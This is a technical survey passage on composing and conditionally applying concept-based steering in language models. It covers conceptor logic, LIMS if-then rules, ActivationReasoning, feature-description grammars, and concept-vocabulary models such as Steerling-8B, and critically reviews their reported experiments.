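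Even with soft weights, AND sharply reduces the weight of directions that are similar but not identical in the two conceptors. Suppose each conceptor gives a weight of 0.99 to one direction in a plane and 0.01 to the perpendicular direction. If both favor the same direction, AND gives it a weight of 0.98. If their favored directions are 10 degrees apart, the highest weight AND gives to any direction is 0.40, and at 30 degrees it is 0.07.

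### Shared directions and joint effects

Suppose a user wants text that is both Spanish and concise. "Spanish" moves hidden states along (1, 0), "concise" moves them along (0, 1), and each concept's conceptor gives its own direction a weight of 0.99 and the other a weight of 0.01. AND then gives both directions a weight of about 0.01, which nearly removes both concepts. AND therefore works worse when the concepts are better separated, whereas Kang and colleagues conjectured the opposite for added vectors.

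A text with both properties might have the hidden state (3, 2), the sum of a Spanish part (3, 0) and a concise part (0, 2). This state lies in the space that the two directions span. Jaeger proves that OR keeps this combined space, while AND keeps only the intersection. So OR is the operation that preserves "Spanish and concise", with a weight of 0.99 for each direction. But OR preserves (3, 0) and (0, 2) equally well, so it allows the combination but doesn't require it. No such filter can make an English state at (0, 2) Spanish, because it only multiplies the Spanish component by a weight, and that component is zero.

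Adding the two concept vectors is closer to what this user wants, with all the problems of strength and interference already described. Conceptors suit requests about what to keep or leave out:

- NOT fits "leave politics out of it". It is a softer version of removing a direction, and with a conceptor trained on both poles it damps left-leaning and right-leaning content alike. It doesn't fit "not left-leaning", which still allows right-leaning text.
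- AND NOT fits "discuss abortion but not LGBTQ rights", where two concepts share material and the user wants only one of them.
- AND between two ordinary conceptors fits "keep to what these subjects have in common". Between two negations, it also fits "neither politics nor sentiment", because a direction then has to pass both filters.
- OR fits "stay within cooking or gardening", where text about either subject, or about both, is acceptable.

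Jaeger's own demonstration stored 16 repeating signals one after another in a network of 100 neurons. The OR of the conceptors for the stored signals described the space already in use, and the NOT of that result described the space still free for the next signal. Three of the signals were repeats and took up almost no extra space, since an aperture of 1,000 kept the weights close to 0 or 1. Once the quota, the fraction of the space in use, approached 1, the network stored the next signal inaccurately. "In use" and "free" are properties of directions, so OR and NOT keep their logical meaning here. But whether a response is in Spanish depends on where its hidden states lie along a direction, which a conceptor's weights don't specify.

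## Written definitions and if-then rules over internal features

Several systems use thresholds to turn concept vectors into statements that are either true or false. This lets them express conditions such as "if the text is in Spanish", which a conceptor can't. Someone can then write a rule such as "if the request is harmful, refuse" and attach an edit to it. The rule is explicit, unlike a vector, but each concept in it still depends on a detector built from examples.

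### One rule made of two vectors

Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, implements rules of the form "if concept P is present, show behaviour Q". The method, called LIMS, uses one vector p to detect P and another vector q to steer towards Q:

edit = q if p · h > b, otherwise 0

Here h is the information that the attention heads at one layer have gathered for a token, and LIMS adds the edit to the output they write into the residual stream. Suppose p is (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold b is 5. If h is (3, 5), its dot product with p is 5.8, which is above the threshold, so LIMS adds q. If h is (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so LIMS adds nothing.

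To compute p, LIMS subtracts the mean state on inputs without P from the mean state on inputs with P, then removes the component along the mean without P. The vector q is the mean state on inputs where the model showed Q, minus the mean state on inputs where P was present but the model didn't show Q. Using separate vectors for detection and steering makes sense, because some vectors that detected concepts well in AxBench steered badly. A second version of LIMS drops the threshold and adds (p · h)q, which can be merged into the model's weights. In the example, this version would add 5.8q and 2q, so it relies on p · h being close to zero when P is absent.

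An if-then rule in LIMS works more like an if-statement in a program than a logical implication. In logic, "if P then Q" also means that P must be absent when Q is absent, but LIMS does not make that inference.

Kalajdzievski tested four rules on Mistral 7B Instruct at one middle layer, with 100 training examples per rule. Three of them end in a fixed kind of answer:

- If a given answer contains made-up information, reply "yes" (the HaluEval dataset).
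- If the text provided doesn't answer the question, decline to answer (SQuAD 2).
- If the request is harmful, refuse (AdvBench), even though the prompt ends with words that make it look as if the model has already agreed.

The table averages accuracy on inputs with and without the condition. For HaluEval, both versions of LIMS also include the opposite rule, "if not P, then not Q". DPO (direct preference optimisation) is a standard way to fine-tune a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

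| Method | HaluEval | SQuAD 2 | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 50.5 | 78.6 | 52.6 |
| LIMS | 83.0 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| LIMS, mergeable version | 84.7 | 79.9 | 94.8 |
| DPO | 98.9 | 61.9 | 99.8 |

Adding q to every AdvBench prompt made the model refuse 80.0% of harmful requests, but also more than half of the harmless ones. Adding q only when the rule's condition was met made it refuse 73.6% of harmful requests and fewer than 4% of harmless ones. DPO did better than LIMS on two of the tasks, but those two DPO models got worse at open-ended conversation, and the LIMS models didn't. On SQuAD 2, DPO with 20,000 examples only matched LIMS with 500.

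The detector reached 83.6% accuracy on HaluEval, but Kalajdzievski found that answer length alone is enough to classify this dataset with 85% accuracy. The detector may therefore have learned little about hallucination. SQuAD 2 is a better test because the training and test questions cover different topics.

LIMS has one real advantage for predictability, which is that someone can measure its two halves separately:

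P(Q) = P(detector fires) × P(steering works when it fires) + P(detector doesn't fire, but the model shows Q anyway)

For instance, if the detector fires on 90% of harmful requests, steering makes the model refuse 80% of those, and the model refuses another 1% unaided, the total refusal rate is 73%. Estimates from the 100 training examples matched the test results within their 95% confidence intervals. With 500 training examples, however, the false-alarm rates fell outside the intervals.

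Other systems also make steering conditional. *GAPS* (2026) describes CAST, which switches steering on when the hidden state is sufficiently aligned with a condition direction, and DSAS, which uses a classifier's output to vary the strength. *GAPS* itself gives each component of the hidden state its own gate. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) describes a method that builds its condition vector from harmful and harmless prompts. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for software that runs language models, lets users set a vector, its layers and its strength in a configuration file. These systems make edits easier to specify, but naming a concept in a configuration file doesn't define it.

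### Several rules and longer conditions

Kalajdzievski installed all four rules in one model, including one that makes it reason step by step on maths problems. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points on HaluEval and 1.1 points on SQuAD 2, and didn't change on the other two tasks. This is good evidence that the rules don't interfere when their conditions apply to different inputs. The experiment didn't test combining two behaviours in the same response, such as answering in Spanish and being concise.

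Longer conditions multiply the detectors' outputs, each of which is 0 or 1. For "if P₁ and P₂, then Q", the edit is

q × f₁ × f₂

so it is zero unless both detectors fire. "Or" needs one rule for each alternative, and "not" needs a detector for the concept's absence. In principle, this covers every formula of propositional logic.

The only test of such conditions is a small customer-service task. The prompt lists keywords such as "refund" and "late_delivery" and gives instructions for choosing one of six replies. One of the rules is "if refund, and not late delivery, and damaged item, apologise for the damage and start a return". The model chose correctly in 51% of cases with the instructions alone, and in 81% when the rules were added. The products therefore work to some extent, but a few lines of ordinary code would get every case right.

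### From features to propositions to conclusions

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, separate the rules from the model entirely. Their method has three stages, which they explain with a rule for recognising the Golden Gate Bridge:

Bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge

The first stage builds a dictionary of concepts. Each entry has a name, a way to compute a score from the features of a sparse autoencoder, and a threshold. The score can come from a single feature, a weighted sum of several, or a small decision tree that tests several features in turn. For a concept such as "Bridge", the method selects features that are more active on tokens with that label than on other tokens. A person can also assign features by hand.

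The second stage compares each token's concept scores with the concepts' thresholds. If "Bridge" scores 5 and its threshold is 3, the excess is 2 and the proposition "Bridge" is true. If it scores 2.5, the proposition is false. For concepts that can't be identified from a single token, such as sarcasm, the method averages the scores over the whole text before applying the threshold.

In the third stage, an ordinary logic program applies the rules repeatedly until they yield no new conclusions. If all three conditions are true, the program adds "Golden Gate Bridge", even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. The conclusion can then trigger steering, which moves the hidden state along the feature directions of a chosen concept by an amount proportional to the state's length.

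The rule's flaws are easy to find because the rule is easy to read. A sentence about the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge satisfies all three conditions, so the rule would misidentify it even with perfect detectors. Nobody could find that mistake by looking at a vector. Helff and colleagues use this rule only as an illustration, and their experiments test other rules.

### What the experiments measure

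The first three experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. PrOntoQA contains puzzles about invented categories. Given statements like "every lempus is a vumpus" and "Alex is a lempus", the model must decide whether another statement is true, which can take up to five steps. In Rail2Country, the colours of a train's three cars match a country's flag, and the model must name the country. A harder version replaces the colours with comparisons such as "like a tomato". ProverQA has logic problems in more natural language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

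| Method | PrOntoQA, 1 step | PrOntoQA, 5 steps | Trains, colours | Trains, comparisons | ProverQA, easy | ProverQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 36.8 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama, majority of four reasoned answers | 92.4 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 83.7 | 75.4 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 46.4 |
| ActivationReasoning, Llama | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 92.8 | 70.8 |
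| ActivationReasoning, Gemma | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 69.6 |

ActivationReasoning is as accurate with five steps as with one, as one would expect, because its logic program receives the puzzle's statements already translated into rules and doesn't get worse at five steps. The language model only has to supply the propositions in the question and turn the conclusion into an answer, while the other models have to read the puzzle's statements as text.

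Helff and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned models the same rules as structured text, and these models still performed at chance on PrOntoQA. That makes the comparison fairer, but the models still had no logic program to call. On the trains with explicit colours, ActivationReasoning took 0.37 seconds per question, compared with 1.65 seconds for an instruction-tuned Llama that wrote out its reasoning once.

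The train rules show that a written rule can leave out part of what the system does. Helff and colleagues write France as "blue AND white AND red" and the Netherlands as "red AND white AND blue". These conditions are logically identical because the order of terms joined by AND doesn't matter. ActivationReasoning usually distinguished the two countries when the colours were explicit, so its implementation must use the order of the cars, which the formulas don't specify.

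The fourth experiment, on safety, used only Llama. It has 14 rules, such as "terrorism → unsafe", for categories in the BeaverTails dataset. Single features without tuned thresholds had an average balanced accuracy of 57.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Single features with tuned thresholds reached 73.4%, combinations of five features 79.2%, and decision trees 83.0%. The experiment doesn't test whether steering makes responses safer, only whether the features can detect unsafe content. It also doesn't include an ordinary text classifier, so it can't show whether the features detect unsafe content better than one would.

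Helff and colleagues' tests on PrOntoQA suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings, although they describe it as stable across a broad range of them. With Gemma, accuracy on one-step problems was 93.6% at a steering strength of 0.4, but 75.8% at 0.3 and 78.0% at 0.5. Using five features per concept instead of seven lowered accuracy to 59.3%.

### Exact rules with inexact parts

Both systems apply their rules exactly, but their detectors make mistakes. If three detectors each catch 95% of cases and their misses are independent, a rule that needs all three catches about 86% (0.95³). The rule catches 95% if all three detectors miss the same cases, and 85% if no two miss the same case.

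Weaker detectors make the problem much worse. The LIMS detector for unanswerable questions caught 70.6% of them. Three independent detectors of that quality would all fire in only 35% of the cases where they should. If steering then worked 80% of the time, the model would behave as intended in 28% of those cases.

Joining concepts with "and" makes misses more common and false alarms rarer, while "or" does the reverse. "Not" swaps the two kinds of error, so when a detector misses "refund", "not refund" is wrongly marked true. The 14 safety rules act as one large "or", because a text is unsafe if it falls into any category. If each detector wrongly fired on 5% of harmless texts, independently of the others, together they would flag 51% of them. The 83.0% for decision trees is an average over the separate categories, so it doesn't measure how often the combined rule raises a false alarm.

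A chain of five rules is as reliable as one rule if every step follows from the same detected proposition, because the extra steps add no detection errors. But if that proposition is false, the logic program will derive everything that follows from it. It also can't account for doubtful detections, because a score just above the threshold counts the same as a very high one. Helff and colleagues suggest using a program that reasons with probabilities but haven't tested one.

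### Would a classifier and a prompt do as well?

A simple alternative to conditional steering is to detect the condition and then add an instruction to the prompt or print a fixed reply. Neither paper tests this, but their results allow rough estimates.

The LIMS detectors correctly classified 83.6% of the test inputs for HaluEval, 80.1% for SQuAD 2 and 98.2% for AdvBench, while LIMS itself scored 83.0%, 79.6% and 85.0%. The required response is "yes" for HaluEval, a statement that the information is missing for SQuAD 2, and a refusal for AdvBench. A program that printed the right sentence whenever the detector fired would therefore have done about as well as LIMS on HaluEval and SQuAD 2, and much better on AdvBench.

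For the maths rule, Kalajdzievski reports accuracy as a percentage of the model's accuracy when prompted to think step by step. On this scale, the unedited model scored 55.5 and LIMS scored 72.2. The detector recognised 90.2% of the maths questions and wrongly fired on only 0.5% of the others. If the program had added the step-by-step instruction whenever the detector fired, and the missed questions were no harder than the rest, the score would have been about 0.902 × 100 + 0.098 × 55.5 = 96.

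ActivationReasoning also lost accuracy at the steering step. With explicit colours, its detectors for Llama identified every colour correctly, so the rules had enough information to pick the right country. But steering Llama towards that country's name gave the right answer only 74.7% of the time, and 5% for Nigeria, so printing the logic program's conclusion would have been more reliable.

Ordinary prompting also seems stronger than the main comparisons suggest. For AdvBench, Kalajdzievski left out a version of the ten-example prompt that scored at least 99.4%, on the grounds that its examples revealed the attack. But the paper's sample prompt for building the LIMS rule contains the same kind of attack, so the rule was apparently built with that information too. On SQuAD 2, the ten-example prompt came within a point of LIMS. That score is slightly uncertain because the three runs behind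 it, as listed in the appendix, average only half as much, but separate results for the two kinds of question support the higher figure.

The evidence supports reading concepts from hidden states more strongly than it supports acting on them through an edit. Reading takes little compute, can be checked one concept at a time, and can use information that the model doesn't act on. In SQuAD 2, the detector could recognise 70.6% of unanswerable questions, but the unedited model declined only 24.0% of them. An edit might still be better for behaviours that need fine control over strength or that a prompt can't produce, but the experiments with these four rules and the logic puzzles don't test that.

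### A grammar for describing features

If the detectors are the weak point, more precise definitions of what they detect might help. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace free-form feature labels with a small formal language. It's modelled on regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. There are three basic terms:

- [:symbol color:] matches exactly the text "color".
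- [:lexeme color:] matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- [:field color:] matches members of the category, such as "red" and "blue".

Terms can follow one another, be alternatives or be optional, and a context can restrict where they apply. For example, this expression matches forms of "cover" in writing about journalism:

@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])

A plain-language label for the same feature was 20 words long and included a note that the context was often critical. The structure also makes it easier to predict what activates a feature. A reader can tell from [:lexeme expect:] [:symbol to:] that "expects to" should activate the feature, but the label "the phrase 'expected to'" leaves this unclear.

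Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 features per layer in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then score the descriptions. The formal descriptions were about as accurate as those from the better of two plain-language methods, although statistical tests confirmed this for only some of the measures. The formal ones had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the more accurate plain-language method and 55 for the other.

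The language has an exact grammar, but applying some of its terms takes judgement. A program can check whether a text contains "color", but a person or language model has to decide whether "salmon" is a colour or whether a paragraph is about journalism. The language only describes features that already exist, so writing a new expression doesn't produce a feature or an edit. In slides for a 2026 conference, Boggust and colleagues mention that researchers could design similar languages for steering and safety rules.

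### A direction computed from a phrase

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, do compute a direction from text. Their method, Concept Lens, is mainly meant for reading hidden states, but the same directions can be used for edits. It places a phrase such as "black hole" in a fixed prompt that asks the model to keep the concept in mind and then continues with an unrelated sentence about Paris. The direction is a weighted average over token positions t in that sentence:

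v = sum of αₜ(hₜ − μₜ)

Here hₜ is the hidden state at position t, μₜ is a background vector for that position, and the weights αₜ sum to 1. The Paris sentence never changes, so any difference from the background should come from the phrase. The weights are set once per model using single-token concepts, so a new phrase needs no contrasting texts or training.

To test whether the directions preserve meaning, Gong and colleagues split 500 ordinary words into two tokens each, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". They compared the direction produced for each split word with the known directions for all 500 whole words. The correct word ranked first in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. Averaging the directions of the two tokens reached at most 66.8%, and would also give "black hole" and "hole black" the same direction.

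They then tested the directions as edits, using questions that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, a model needs the concept of a black hole to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The edit replaces the direction for that concept with the direction for another, and succeeds if the answer changes to match. Across 2,400 trials on each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the new answer entered the ten most likely tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. In 16% to 59% of trials, the old answer also dropped out of the top ten.

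These are real effects from directions computed before anyone saw what they did. The top ten is a lenient standard, however, since the new answer might still be much less likely than the first choice. The edits also required more than text, because Gong and colleagues set each one's strength by measuring the hidden state on a question that involved the new concept. Someone with only a phrase would have to find the strength another way.

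The phrases in these trials name things the model has already learned, and the edits change one step in recalling a fact. An instruction such as "answer in at most forty words, without restating the question" would have to control a whole response. It also has two parts, and the method does not ensure that the direction for the whole sentence would preserve both.

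## Models built around a named vocabulary of concepts

Nearly all the methods so far look for concepts inside a finished model. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this makes control unreliable. The model may never have formed the concept someone wants, and two edits that each work alone may not produce the sum of their effects when applied together. Nguyen concludes that reliable, composable control has to be designed into the model. Nguyen works for the company that built Steerling-8B, a language model with about 135,000 built-in concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the model in detail.

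Designers can build in a concept vocabulary without training a whole language model. The designs below are ordered from those that change the least of the network to those that change the most. They differ most in how they handle information that the vocabulary doesn't name.

### Fixed slots beside a frozen model

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves some of a sparse autoencoder's features for concepts chosen in advance. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the model learns its features first and researchers label them afterwards. The concepts in *AlignSAE* come from an ontology, here a fixed list of six relations between a person and a fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The autoencoder has one slot for each relation and 100,000 free features for everything else.

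The autoencoder first learns only to reconstruct hidden states sparsely. A second stage adds three objectives. The first rewards the autoencoder when the most active slot matches the relation in the question. The second penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, to keep information about the relation out of the free features. The third trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the six slots alone.

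Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and then froze it. They edited the model by adding a slot's direction to its hidden state. When they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and added the "birth date" direction at a strength of 2, the model answered with his date of birth. The vocabulary has no slot for Stafford, so this works only because the rest of the hidden state still identifies him.

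At layer 6 of 12, the right slot was the most active for every training question and for 91% of questions with new wording. Swapping the relation gave the correct answer in 54% of cases at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. Most of the wrong answers were still the right kind of answer, such as the wrong university when the correct answer was a university. Counting those as successes raises the rate to about 96% at a strength of 2 and 87% at 10. A very strong edit apparently still selects the relation but obscures which person the question is about.

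The classifier objective may make the slots' names less accurate. To predict which of hundreds of universities is the answer, the six activities would have to carry information about the particular person, which the name "university" doesn't describe. Yang and colleagues also tested only questions about a single relation, so the study doesn't show whether two slots can work together.

### A layer that lets only named concepts through

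*Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) splits a trained model in two and inserts a fixed layer between the parts. The researchers get each concept's direction by running the first part of the model on the concept's name or description and rescaling the result to length one. The new layer scores each hidden state by its dot product with every concept direction, then converts the scores back into a hidden state for the second part. This discards whatever the vocabulary can't express, which is any component of the hidden state at right angles to all the concept directions, so the researchers retrain the second part to imitate the original model.

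The concepts come from Wikipedia's category graph. A search starts with broad categories and favours subcategories whose scores vary more than their parent's across a chosen set of texts. For Yelp reviews, the resulting 100 concepts include "Cuisine", "Pubs" and "Economy", as well as the less obviously relevant "Potato museums".

A user edits a concept by multiplying its score by a factor before the layer converts the list of scores back. This avoids the conflict in the earlier example, where one trained edit set the coordinate along (1, 0) to 7 and the other set the coordinate along (0.6, 0.8) to 2. A concept layer with these two directions would set the two scores to 7 and 2 and convert the list once, giving (7, −2.75), a state that neither order of the trained edits could reach. Edits to the scores therefore don't depend on order, as long as no concept's direction is a combination of the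 others.

Bidusa and Markovitch experimented on a small six-layer encoder, which turns sentences into vectors but doesn't generate text, and trained classifiers on its output. With a layer whose concepts they had chosen for the task, accuracy was 90.84% on Yelp reviews, compared with 90.78% for the original model. Results on news topics and encyclopedia entries were equally close. They tested editing in only one demonstration, where they reduced the "Economy" concept so that complaints about price would count for less. They show three reviews that changed from negative to positive, but don't report how many others changed or whether those changes were correct. One of the three reviewers also complained that the food wasn't anything special, so that change may be wrong.

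The Yelp result also shows that a concept's score can carry information its name doesn't suggest. None of the 100 concepts refers to satisfaction or disappointment, yet the classifier could tell positive reviews from negative ones as well as before, so that information must have passed through scores named after museums, pubs and religions. Something similar could happen to the price complaints. Reducing "Economy" doesn't change the score for "Trade", which is also on the list, so part of the complaint may still be available to the later layers through that score.

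### Making room for concepts during training

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski intervene earlier, during training. They assign a direction or a few dimensions to each concept they choose, and training pulls labelled examples towards that location. They labelled fewer than 0.1% of the examples for each concept. Training places the unlabelled concepts in the remaining space, and an extra training term keeps concepts apart. Because they know a labelled concept's location in advance, they can remove it temporarily by projecting it out, or permanently by deleting the weights of its dimensions. They report that this hardly affected features at right angles to the concept. They tested autoencoders, however, and a language model has many more overlapping concepts.

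Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in vocabulary of concepts, and trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. To build the vocabulary, the company had another language model write short tags for 44 million passages. The company then clustered the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, each with a name, a one-sentence description and a list of characteristic words. A smaller model labelled the training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B also has 101,196 unnamed concepts, which it learns for itself.

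The automatic names seem reasonable. In a blind test of 34 concepts, people rated how well a name fitted a concept's characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. But a concept's description affects the language model only through the labelled texts, as with the written descriptions in AxBench.

### From a concept's activity to a token's score

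After Steerling-8B's last transformer layer, one small network computes an activity between 0 and 1 for each named concept, and another does the same for the unnamed ones. Each concept also has a learned vector. The model writes the final hidden state as

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + … + ε

Here k₁ and K₁ are the activity and vector of the first named concept, u₁ and U₁ are those of the first unnamed concept, and ε is the remainder. In the final version, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones count for each token. As in other transformers, a token's score is the dot product of this sum with the token's vector W. A named concept therefore adds

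k(K · W)

to a token's score. Suppose "tenancy law" has the vector (3, 4) and an activity of 0.8, and the token "lease" has the vector (0.3, 0.4). The dot product is 2.5, so the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score of "lease". If "medicine" has the vector (2, −1) and an activity of 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Halving the activity of "tenancy law" lowers the score by exactly 1 and leaves the 0.1 from "medicine" unchanged. Edits to any number of concepts add up in the same way.

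This is the basis of Nguyen's claim that the model supports "concept algebra", in which users add, remove and combine concepts while the model runs. The additivity isn't new, since vectors added to the final hidden state of any standard transformer also have additive effects on the scores. The sum above is exact for any choice of concept vectors because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Steerling-8B's training contributes vectors that should match their names and a remainder that should be small.

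An edit to an activity also has to hold ε fixed. If the model recomputed ε after someone set "tenancy law" to zero, ε would grow by exactly the amount the edit removed, and the scores wouldn't change.

### Why the text need not be additive

The effects of edits add up in token scores but not in probabilities, because the probabilities of all tokens must total 100%. Suppose "lease" and "doctor" both have a score of 0, a filler word has a score of 2, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probability of "lease" is then about 11%. An edit for tenancy law that adds 2 to its score raises this to 47%. If a medical edit also adds 2 to the score of "doctor", the probability of "lease" falls to 33%, although the medical edit doesn't change its score.

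Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Once it has written "lease", that word becomes part of the input for the remaining positions and changes the activities of many concepts there. The contributions still add up at each step, but the activities depend on earlier edits in ways the formula doesn't describe.

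The steering method that Guide Labs describes is even further from the additive formula. It rescales the concept's vector to length one and adds it to the hidden states of masked positions at every layer from a chosen one onwards, rather than just raising the concept's activity at the end. This is ordinary activation steering with a vector that is one of the model's learned parameters. The edit passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the concept activities, so the additive formula doesn't guarantee its effect.

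To combine several concepts, Guide Labs adds their vectors and rescales the sum to length one. It sets the steering strength by dividing a fixed target by the most that the direction can raise any token's score. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular vectors of equal length and promote different tokens. At a strength of 1, the first raises its top token's score by 4, and the second raises its own top token's score by 2. With a target of 8, they get strengths of 2 and 4 when used alone. If the same rule applies to the combined direction, each gets a strength of 2, which is half of what the second concept gets alone.

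Suppression needs a different operation. Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the scores of tokens that the concept promotes, but raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". To avoid this, the company subtracts only the positive contributions:

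new score = old score − s × max(0, K · W)

where s is the suppression strength and K has length one. It combines this with a negative edit to the earlier hidden states. The formula is a sensible answer to the difficulty of turning subtraction into "not", but it works on individual tokens. Suppressing tenancy law would lower the score of "lease" even in a sentence about leasing a car.

### What the company measured

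Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model judged how strongly each continuation expressed the concept and how well written it was. The technical paper later used similar ratings, each 0, 1 or 2, for 72 random concepts. The table's last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

| Test | Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 concepts | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
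| 100 concepts | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| 72 concepts, after main training | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| 72 concepts, after main training | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| 72 concepts, after main training | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 72 concepts, after further training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly works in the first test, and quality falls by only 16%. But if the scale was the same, an average of 0.783 means that only 39% to 78% of the responses expressed the concept at all. Another problem is that the harmonic mean combines averages over many responses. When Guide Labs calculated it separately for each response, the last score in the table dropped from 1.148 to 0.963.

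The first test has no comparison with prompting. In the second, a prompt with the concept's name and description expressed the concept less strongly than steering, but it produced much better text and scored higher overall. Further training raised steering's score almost to the prompt's. However, the prompt was scored on the model before that training. The training also improved the model's general abilities, so it might have improved prompting too. These scores can't be compared directly with those from AxBench, because AxBench also rates whether the response follows an instruction.

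All these scores are for one concept at a time. Nguyen gives examples of steering with several concepts but does not score them. The 72 concepts in the technical paper's test were also steered one at a time, and both sets of results come from the company that built the model. The results therefore support the claim that built-in vectors can steer, but provide little evidence on whether their effects combine.

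The results after the main training also cast some doubt on the claim that a built-in vocabulary makes control native to the model. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's own vector never activated that concept at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered such edits during training. It therefore added four short phases in which it injected concept vectors and trained the model to respond. One objective rewarded the model for increasing the concept's activity, and another rewarded it for moving probability to the concept's characteristic words. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 without a clear loss on standard benchmarks. The second objective may encourage the model to express a concept through its typical words, which would be less useful for a concept like tact.

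It is unclear how much the vocabulary reduces general ability. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, slightly above Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but well below Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. Guide Labs also trained small models with and without the vocabulary, and concludes that it reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. But the largest of these runs used about 1/250 of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B. Adding the vocabulary also made the best model size grow faster with computing power in ordinary language models and more slowly in diffusion models. The effect therefore seems to change with scale, in a way that the small models can't yet determine.

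### Where the unnamed information goes

A fixed vocabulary will omit some of what a model needs. Guide Labs acknowledges that its library mostly describes the topics of texts, so it handles a topic such as "tenancy law" better than an instruction such as "answer in at most forty words, without restating the question". Proponents usually reply that the rest of the network can represent whatever the vocabulary leaves out. Steerling-8B has both unnamed concepts and the remainder ε for this purpose.

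The model seems to need ε, a channel that nobody can read as concepts, and Guide Labs kept it. The company also trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters without ε, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at around 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with ε and 25% for guessing.

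But a channel that can carry unnamed information can also carry a second copy of a named concept, and editing the named copy would leave the second copy unchanged. Guide Labs penalises linear dependence between the named and unnamed parts, much as Yang and colleagues penalise correlation between their slots and free features. The company's measure of dependence rose sharply in the last third of main training. Further training with a penalty that also covered ε reduced it by 19%.

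A linear penalty can't rule out a second copy of a concept in the unnamed part. Suppose a number in the named part is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and a number in the unnamed part is its square. Their correlation is zero, but you can tell from the second number exactly when the first is zero. Guide Labs argues that linear independence is the right requirement because token scores depend linearly on the parts. This argument is reasonable for dividing up one token's score, but it doesn't cover information that affects later tokens through nonlinear layers. The penalty is also averaged over many tokens, so a second copy of a rare concept would add little to it.

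Guide Labs also reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of the model's predictions. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts, which a user can read, contribute on their own. It also sums the contributions' absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other out still count towards the concepts' share. For example, if the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unnamed concepts subtract 4 and ε adds 1, the concepts' share is (5 + 4)/10, or 90%, even though ε equals half of the total score of 2.

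Leakage can also occur in the other direction, when a named concept encodes information unrelated to its name. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To discourage this, training often replaces the model's own concept activities with the correct labels, which limits the extra information they can carry. In a small model, the company tried phasing out these replacements early. A language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that the concept promoted most, and the average levelled off at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when labels continued to replace half of the activities. Steerling-8B's further training also phased out the replacements, since no labels are available in normal use, but its rating stayed at about 3.8.

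The ratings and penalties are indirect evidence about leakage. A more direct test would suppress a named concept and check whether readers or a separate classifier can still find it in the text. Nguyen uses a suitable example, in which a tenant asks about a landlord who won't return a deposit and the edit should stop the model from discussing tenancy law. This is a hard case because the question contains "landlord" and "lease", and setting the concept's activity to zero at the end doesn't stop the earlier layers from processing those words. The model could then give much the same advice through a neighbouring legal concept, an unnamed concept or ε. The scores in the table all measure how well the model adds a concept, so they don't test for this.
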